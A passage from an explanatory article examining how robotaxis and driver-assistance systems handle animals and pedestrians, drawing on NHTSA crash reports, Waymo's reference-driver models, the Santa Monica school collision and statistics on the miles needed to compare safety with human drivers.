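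The bystander was the other source of information. Software that treats a person beside the car only as someone to avoid hitting will record their position and miss what they are doing. A human driver would probably wonder why someone was paying so much attention to the underside of the car. Waymo's slower, Gemini-based network might have been able to interpret the bystander's behavior within several seconds. In the Zoox case, the operator on board could work out where the dog was and reverse, but a driverless car has no one inside to do that.

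Animals lying in the road pose another problem. In March 2026, an Avride test car drove over a duck lying on a street in Austin, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14654* (2026). At 24 km/h (15 mph), the car could have stopped in about 6 m, so it probably had enough room unless something hid the duck. Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026) reports that Avride paused testing on the roads around the nearby lake while it investigated. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* records that in October 2024 a Waymo hit a small dog that another vehicle had apparently already knocked down.

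Either car may have failed to detect the animal, or may have detected something low and classified it as safe to drive over. The collision would look the same to an observer in both cases. Mitra points out that a car can't stop for every branch or foam cooler, especially when someone is following closely, but that is a weak reason for not stopping at 24 km/h on a street beside a lake with ducks.

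### Deer and raccoons on faster roads

Waymo's cars now encounter wild animals at higher speeds. At 1:03 a.m. one day in May 2026, a deer ran out from the right in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and a driverless Waymo hit it at 77 km/h (48 mph). NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) lists no injury to the passenger, who wasn't wearing a seat belt, but the car had to be towed. Waymo didn't report whether the car braked.

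With a response time of 0.5 s, the car would have needed about 40 m to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 1.8 s, enough time for a deer running at 10 m/s to cover 18 m. To stop short of the deer's path, the car would have had to react while the deer was still well outside the lane, perhaps among trees, so even a very quick system could have hit it. The filing doesn't show how close the car came to avoiding the deer, or whether the car had slowed because it was dark.

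In January 2026, a raccoon ran into the path of a Waymo traveling at 79 km/h (49 mph) in Del Valle, Texas. The car slowed but hit the raccoon and needed a tow, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026). Waymo also reported an earlier collision with an animal on a freeway (NHTSA, 2024). The earlier freeway cases had test drivers on board.

Slowing in a straight line and hitting the raccoon may have been the right choice, and safety bodies advise human drivers to do the same. Tran and colleagues cite a German ethics code for automated driving that requires a system to accept harm to animals if that prevents injury to people. So a dead animal doesn't by itself mean the software responded badly.

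None of these filings involves a coyote, a horse or a cow, but that is weak evidence about how the cars would handle them, because robotaxis still do most of their driving in cities, where livestock is rare. Hitting a horse would also be much more dangerous than hitting a raccoon.

### The collisions that don't happen

Crash databases leave out most of the animals that cars avoid. To find such cases, Tran and colleagues analysed 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions about animals and autonomous machines. Fifteen of the videos showed road vehicles, mostly Teslas and Waymos. Successful detections were more common than failures. Teslas using Full Self-Driving slowed, braked or changed course for deer, bears and smaller animals, and Waymos seemed to detect dogs reliably, with or without their owners.

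In both collisions on video, a Tesla hit a stationary deer at night. The October 2024 case may be one of them. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a motionless animal in the dark may be harder for Tesla's cameras to detect than a running one. A stationary deer lacks the movement that helps software separate an animal from the background.

The screen inside a car is a poor guide to what the software has detected. Teslas displayed deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. One drove around a dead animal that did not appear on its screen. The display is for the passengers, and the planner can respond to a solid object that the display has no picture for.

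The videos can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people mostly upload dramatic encounters. The researchers removed one source of bias by leaving out company publicity and staged tests, but an owner whose car slows gently for a deer 80 m away is still less likely to upload the video, and may not even notice the event. Published research adds little. Only 9 of the 45 papers in the study's review had collected data on encounters between animals and machines, and those covered subjects such as drones, delivery robots and lawnmowers.

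Some successful stops appear in the crash data because another driver hits the car that stopped. In NHTSA's *Report 30610-15722*, a Zoox robotaxi in Austin stopped for a pedestrian with a dog on a lead, and the car behind hit the robotaxi. In Los Angeles in May 2025, a Waymo braked for a dog that had come off the pavement, and its test driver took over and kept braking. *Report 30270-10837* lists that collision as one with a passenger car. A search limited to crashes with animals would miss both cases.

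### Why the crash reports don't give a rate

Companies must report a wider range of crashes for driverless cars than for driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in force since June 2025, requires them to report a driverless car's crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. For driver assistance, damage or a tow alone is not enough. In October 2024, a Tesla owner hit a deer, with little damage and no injuries. A similar crash today would not appear in this data. Avride, by contrast, filed a report about hitting a duck, which did not dent its car.

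Counting reports would therefore make driverless cars look worse than cars with driver assistance, even if the driverless cars hit fewer animals per mile. Comparing years is also difficult, because NHTSA's earlier rules required a report of any driverless crash that caused property damage or injury. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes filed driver-assistance reports under driverless systems, and vice versa. According to the City of Austin, reports of less serious crashes can take about 45 days to reach the agency, so data for the latest months are always incomplete.

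Redactions remove the details that would show which step failed. Tesla was the only operator of driverless systems to black out every account of its crashes, and it argued that publishing them would harm it financially. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists the 17 accounts Tesla released, and the dog is the only animal in them. By July 2026 the number of Tesla's reports had risen to 22, according to Electrek (2026).

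Accounts of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance can still be redacted. NHTSA's *Report 13781-10653* shows that a Tesla going 111 km/h (69 mph) in Las Vegas was in a crash with a passenger car, but not what happened. A similar redaction in a report of a crash with a deer would hide whether the car braked. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a searchable copy of NHTSA's data, has 2,686 reports but includes only those whose vehicle numbers match fleets that the site tracks, so it is not a full count.

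Calculating a collision rate also requires mileage, which the crash reports don't contain. Waymo (2025) publishes its driverless miles by location, but these exclude miles driven with a test driver on board, as in some of its animal collisions, including the one with a raccoon in Texas. The published figures also don't show how many of the miles were on roads with deer nearby.

Even with perfect records, there would be too few collisions to estimate a rate precisely. If the Burlingame deer were the only one that Waymo's cars had hit in 200 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 36 million miles to one per 8 billion. Most of those miles were also on city streets, so the result would be of almost no use for estimating the risk on a forest road in Pennsylvania in November.

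## Would a human driver have done better?

Whether a human driver would have done better depends on which driver the car is compared with. A driverless Waymo was going 77 km/h in the dark when it hit a deer in Burlingame in May 2026. An alert person driving at that speed might well have hit the deer too. A drunk driver would probably have done worse, and a cautious one might have been going more slowly.

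In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study for Waymo, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) chose as their benchmark a sober driver whose eyes are always on the hazard, and they acknowledge that no such person exists. They also discuss using the drivers in real fatal crashes (many of whom were impaired), a driver with an average response, or an ideal driver limited only by physics. They distinguish an average response from an average crash rate. Someone whose response was average every time would crash much less than the average motorist, because real drivers are alert on one trip and drowsy or distracted on the next.

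The two main ways to compare a learned driving system with a human driver are to test it against a reference driver and to compare crash totals over millions of miles.

### Three models of a human driver

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping on highways, uses the simplest kind of reference driver, a fixed-delay model. The model brakes at a set rate after a set delay, which begins when the hazard becomes perceptible. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage in a regulation. Scanlon and colleagues object that real drivers respond sooner and brake harder when a situation is more urgent, and that it is often unclear when the delay should begin. If it begins when a grazing deer comes into view, for example, the model brakes before the deer has moved.

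Waymo's NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict) measures response time from the first surprising evidence, as Engström and colleagues proposed. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what the driver initially expects and must realise instead. It then uses a formula to calculate a single response time from people's annotations of that change.

Once that time has passed, NIEON brakes. Its deceleration rises by 30 m/s² per second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 s. Waymo also simulates braking while swerving to each side, with a sideways acceleration of up to 6.4 m/s², and rules out any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object. If another vehicle is crossing and might stop in the way, the model can't swerve behind it, because people in that position usually swerve in the direction the other vehicle is moving.

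The choice of model can decide whether a driving system passes. Take a deer that bursts from behind trees in front of a car going 100 km/h. The formula for conflicts with a car ahead gives a response time of about 0.7 s, and with NIEON's braking the car stops in about 70 m. A model with a fixed delay of 1.5 s needs about 90 m. A driving system that needs 80 m would beat the fixed-delay driver and lose to NIEON. (This is only an illustration, since Waymo fits separate formulas for other types of conflict, and 1.5 s is not the delay in the UN rule.)

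In 2026, Waymo introduced its newest model, ReD (Reference Driver), which needs no human annotations and keeps revising its plan as the situation changes. NIEON responds only once, at a time calculated from human annotations. ReD is based on a model from *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). That model uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low over time.

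The simulated driver runs in a repeating cycle. It first estimates the other vehicle's position and speed using only what a person could see, which is how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it appears to grow. It does not register growth below a certain rate, so it is slow to detect that a distant car is braking.

The driver then imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring lawful ones such as staying in lane, because a driver who took every physically possible path seriously would brake for all oncoming traffic. If the other vehicle starts to break the rules, the driver favours lawful paths less and imagines a wider range.

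If some of those paths end in a collision, the current plan becomes surprising, in the sense that it no longer leads to what the driver wants and expects. The surprise adds up from one moment to the next. Below a threshold, the driver carries on with the existing plan. Above it, the driver considers a limited number of new combinations of braking, steering and accelerating, and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy:

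expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well a plan satisfies the driver's preferences, which are to avoid a collision or at least soften it, keep a safety margin, stay in lane, keep up speed, and not brake or steer harshly. Epistemic value measures how much the plan would help the driver find out what is happening, for example by moving to see past an obstruction. Moving the foot between pedals takes another 0.2 s.

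In one simulated run, the car ahead braked while the driver was following 1.5 s behind at 54 km/h. The driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking and another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise to trigger a new plan. Moving the foot took 0.2 s, for a total response time of 1.4 s.

A deer would be harder to model than a car, because deer don't follow traffic rules. If the modellers assumed that deer usually stay on the verge, the simulated driver would respond late to one that bolted, but if they assumed that a deer might go anywhere, the driver would slow down for every deer in sight. Deer behaviour varies too much for observations to settle which assumption is right, so the modellers would have to judge what a competent driver does.

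### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared their model with human data in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third, so the third is the most convincing test.

In the first scenario, a car ahead braked suddenly. Over 896 simulated runs, the model responded sooner when the gap was shorter, closely matching the trend earlier research had found in people. In the second scenario, an oncoming car moved into the driver's lane, as in the British simulator study by Johnson and colleagues. When the other car came down the middle of the lane, 19 of the 22 people hit it, and the model hit it in 82% of runs. The model was less accurate about steering. When the other car only just crossed the centre line, the model typically began to steer at least half a second later than people did.

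The third test used a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's lane without giving way. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 s of the human drivers'. Both the model and the people crashed often in the harder version, but the model crashed slightly less, perhaps because about a tenth of the people hit the other car without any noticeable reaction. Those people may have been distracted, and the model does not simulate distraction.

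The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model responded much faster and avoided every collision in the harder Canadian scenario. But when the oncoming car only just crossed the centre line, this version usually crashed, because it stopped in the other car's path and could no longer steer out of the way. Having the full model evaluate ten times as many plans cut its collision rate with the car in the middle of the lane from 82% to 52%.

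A realistic reference driver therefore needs human limitations built in, and their strength affects how often it crashes. A company could set itself an easy benchmark by limiting its model's planning too much. The model's match with people in the Canadian data is good evidence that this did not happen here, although four of the seven researchers work at Waymo. Waymo has released the code for non-commercial research, so others can check the settings.

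All three scenarios involved one other vehicle that didn't react to the driver, so they give no direct evidence that the model responds as people do to a running child or deer. The model's looming threshold, for example, mattered when a car ahead braked but had little effect when a car came from the side, as animals usually do.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Arizona

Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's system with NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm had reconstructed 91 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then replaced one of the drivers in the simulations with its own system. It excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph (72 km/h) and in places its maps didn't cover.

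In 39 simulations, Waymo's car had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, another vehicle hit it from behind and neither braking nor steering could help. In 20, the car slowed or gave way early enough that no emergency arose. The other 16 required hard braking or swerving, so researchers replaced Waymo's system with NIEON at the start of the emergency to test whether NIEON could do better.

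| Type of conflict | Cases | Prevented by Waymo's system | Prevented by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Waymo's system removed 93% of the estimated risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The remaining risk was therefore more than twice as high with NIEON (16%) as with Waymo's system (7%).

Sixteen cases are too few to prove much. The whole difference in collisions comes from two cases, and if the two drivers were equally good, Waymo would do better in both a quarter of the time. The severity results are somewhat stronger. In all six cases where at least one driver crashed, the estimated injury risk was lower with Waymo's system, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the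 car's path, so they are largely repeats of one kind of test.

None of the 16 conflicts involved an animal. The conflicts most like a sudden entry were those with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's system and NIEON did equally well in these, so the study provides no evidence that Waymo's system prevents more of these collisions than an attentive person would.

The software is also old, so current software may be better. The paper appeared at an SAE conference in April 2026, but an earlier version has a 2022 copyright notice and describes the software as the one then in commercial use. Waymo did make the simulation harder for its own system in one respect, by giving every part of it a delay near the top of its normal range. But Waymo employees chose the benchmark, ran the simulations and wrote the paper.

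Another problem with using human crashes as test cases is that they leave out mistakes that only machines make. A human driver would probably not have pulled away over KitKat, the cat under the stopped Waymo in San Francisco, while a bystander crouched beside the car. A machine can therefore do well on a collection of human crashes and still have weaknesses that people don't share.

Waymo also uses a driver of this type as a pass mark in its testing. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe simulated emergencies caused by other road users, drawn from human data, Waymo's own tests and expert knowledge. This wider range of cases reduces the problem, provided the experts have thought of the right ones.

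### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and she had minor injuries.

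In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo says that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. Waymo also says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo.

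If Waymo's car and the human both brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2 m later than the car, which is a delay of about 0.26 s at 17 mph.

That quarter of a second matters because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. If the evidence builds up in 0.2 or 0.3 s, as it might when a child runs out from behind an SUV, the formula for conflicts with a car ahead gives a human response time of 0.7 to 0.8 s. To be a quarter of a second faster, Waymo's car would have had to respond in about half a second, which is believable.

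However, the comparison does not show how fast a person would have been going. NIEON starts with the machine's speed and position when the conflict begins, and Waymo's 14 mph figure appears to come from a model of this type. If so, the hypothetical human driver was also travelling at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

The table repeats the calculation for other approach speeds, using assumed response times of 0.5 s for Waymo's car and 0.76 s for the human. These assumptions put the point of impact 7 m ahead of the car when the girl appeared.

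| Driver | Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph (27 km/h) | hits at 6 mph |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph (24 km/h) | stops 0.8 m short |
| Attentive human | 25 mph (40 km/h) | hits at 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph (27 km/h) | hits at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph (24 km/h) | hits at about 9 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph (19 km/h) | stops 1.1 m short |

A human driver who responded 0.26 s later than Waymo's car but drove 5 mph slower would not have hit the girl, for almost any response time one assumes for the car. The car needed less than half a metre more to stop, and at 15 mph it would have stopped in time. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m before it.

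But a driver doing the legal 25 mph would have reached the same point before braking. (The table treats the girl as a fixed obstacle, but a car going that fast would have arrived about half a second earlier, when she was only just entering its path, and might have passed in front of her.) Whether a human would have done better therefore depends mostly on whether they would have slowed down for the queue, which can't be tested with a reference driver that is given the machine's speed.

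The same feature makes NIEON a lenient test of careless driving. If Waymo's car had approached at 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at about 23 mph. On these assumptions, it would still have done better than the human model, which would have hit her at 25 mph. A driving system could therefore speed past every school and still pass such a test each time. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers only what happens once a conflict has begun, and that judging the rest would require a separate model of how people avoid conflicts.

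Waymo says ReD can fill that gap because it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and acts before an emergency. In principle, engineers could start ReD at the corner and let it set the speed past the queue. The three main tests against human data don't show whether that speed would match a careful person's, because in all of them the driver was reacting to another vehicle's sudden move.

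Federal investigators at NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had been appropriately cautious at this earlier stage, given how close it was to the school and that children were about. They are also looking at whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits near schools and at what the car did after the impact. The car had some warning that children might be near, as NHTSA notes that other children and a crossing guard were in the vicinity. Police said that the girl had crossed away from both the crosswalk and the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

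The NTSB released its preliminary findings on 3 March and has not yet determined a probable cause. As of 9 November, NHTSA had not announced an outcome either. On that day it opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after Waymo said it had installed a software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations for this since March. Slow reactions did not cause those violations, and a car that fails to stop for a school bus can be in the wrong place even if it responds to a running child faster than any person could.

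### Comparing crash rates

A crash rate covers all of driving, including speed near schools, attention and emergency braking. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* summarises the most recent independent comparison. Over about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

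Robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that human drivers wouldn't, so IIHS's researchers first reviewed 736 federal reports of crashes with automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. This makes the comparison much fairer, but the 68% depends partly on those judgements. The injury figure should depend on them less, because people are more likely to report a crash that hurts someone.

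The human baseline covers everyone who drove in the same areas in the same years, about 222 billion miles in total, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as careful ones. It is a sensible way to judge whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer, but it doesn't show how robotaxis compare with a sober, attentive driver.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles and half of the crashes. The other drivers would then crash at 56% of the average human rate. A fleet with 68% fewer crashes per mile than the human average would have 42% fewer than these other drivers. In San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human average, Waymo would have 17% more crashes per mile than they would.

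The variation between cities is another reason for caution. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS warned that the sample was small. If the system's performance varies this much across four American cities, the average is a poor guide to how it would do on a country road.

Raw crash counts are even less informative. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 through early October. The fleet was growing, so the increase doesn't show that the cars became less safe. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026. Experts told the newspaper that the data reflect limited operating conditions.

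Those limits can exclude the situations in which a car is most likely to hit an animal. When Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the service couldn't run later because Tesla was still trying to avoid pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The human baseline includes miles driven after midnight. A fleet that stays off the road late at night will have a better record with animals than one that doesn't, even if the two have identical software.

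IIHS also says that, under the current crash reporting system, researchers won't be able to keep making this kind of comparison as fleets grow. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but companies aren't required to, and one with a poor safety record has little reason to do so.

### How many miles would be enough?

If a fleet has had no crashes of a certain kind, its true rate isn't necessarily zero, because it may simply have been lucky. As with the unseen events in a driving log, the chance of having none in N miles is exp(−rN), where r is the rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

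with no events in N miles, r is below 3/N with 95% confidence

Vehicles in the United States travel 3.34 trillion miles a year, and about 39,000 people die on the roads, which is roughly one death per 86 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 260 million miles without a death. In 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would take two and a half years to drive that far.

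The fleet's death count would also have to follow the same rules as the human figure, which includes every death, whoever was to blame. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo and says that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. A fleet can't leave out crashes that others caused if it's being compared with the human figure.

Measuring a rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is low. The statistical error in a count of n random events is about √n, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 events. At one death per 86 million miles, a fleet would have to drive over 8 billion miles to record that many.

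The research institute RAND made this argument in 2016, when it calculated that driverless cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Waymo's growth has since made the lower end of that range practical for one company. RAND concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars on the road, which is one reason they use simulations and reference drivers.

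Collisions with animals are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs far fewer miles to show that it has them less often than human drivers do. Human drivers average one insured animal collision per 2.1 million miles, so a fleet could show that it did better by driving 6.3 million miles without one. Waymo covers that distance in about three weeks.

A fairer test allows for some collisions, because no system would avoid every animal. If a fleet hit five animals in about 22 million miles, the upper 95% limit on its true collision rate would just match the human average. A system that hits animals half as often as human drivers do would be expected to hit about five over that distance.

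The miles being compared have to come from the same sort of driving. Suppose 1% of Waymo's first 200 million miles, or 2 million miles, were on dark roads with as many deer as a typical country road. Even if its cars had hit no animals on those roads, the rule of three would only show that they hit fewer than one per 670,000 miles. Human drivers on rural roads hit at most about one per 650,000 miles, so a perfect record would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from the highest rate human drivers could have.

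Even a perfect record on the other 198 million miles wouldn't improve that limit. Passing a million parked vans without hitting a child is evidence of how a car responds to children in towns, but the car hasn't had to detect a brown animal against trees at 100 km/h with only headlights to see by. A fleet the size of Waymo's in 2025 could drive 22 million miles on country roads in about eleven weeks, but Waymo's passengers are mostly in cities.
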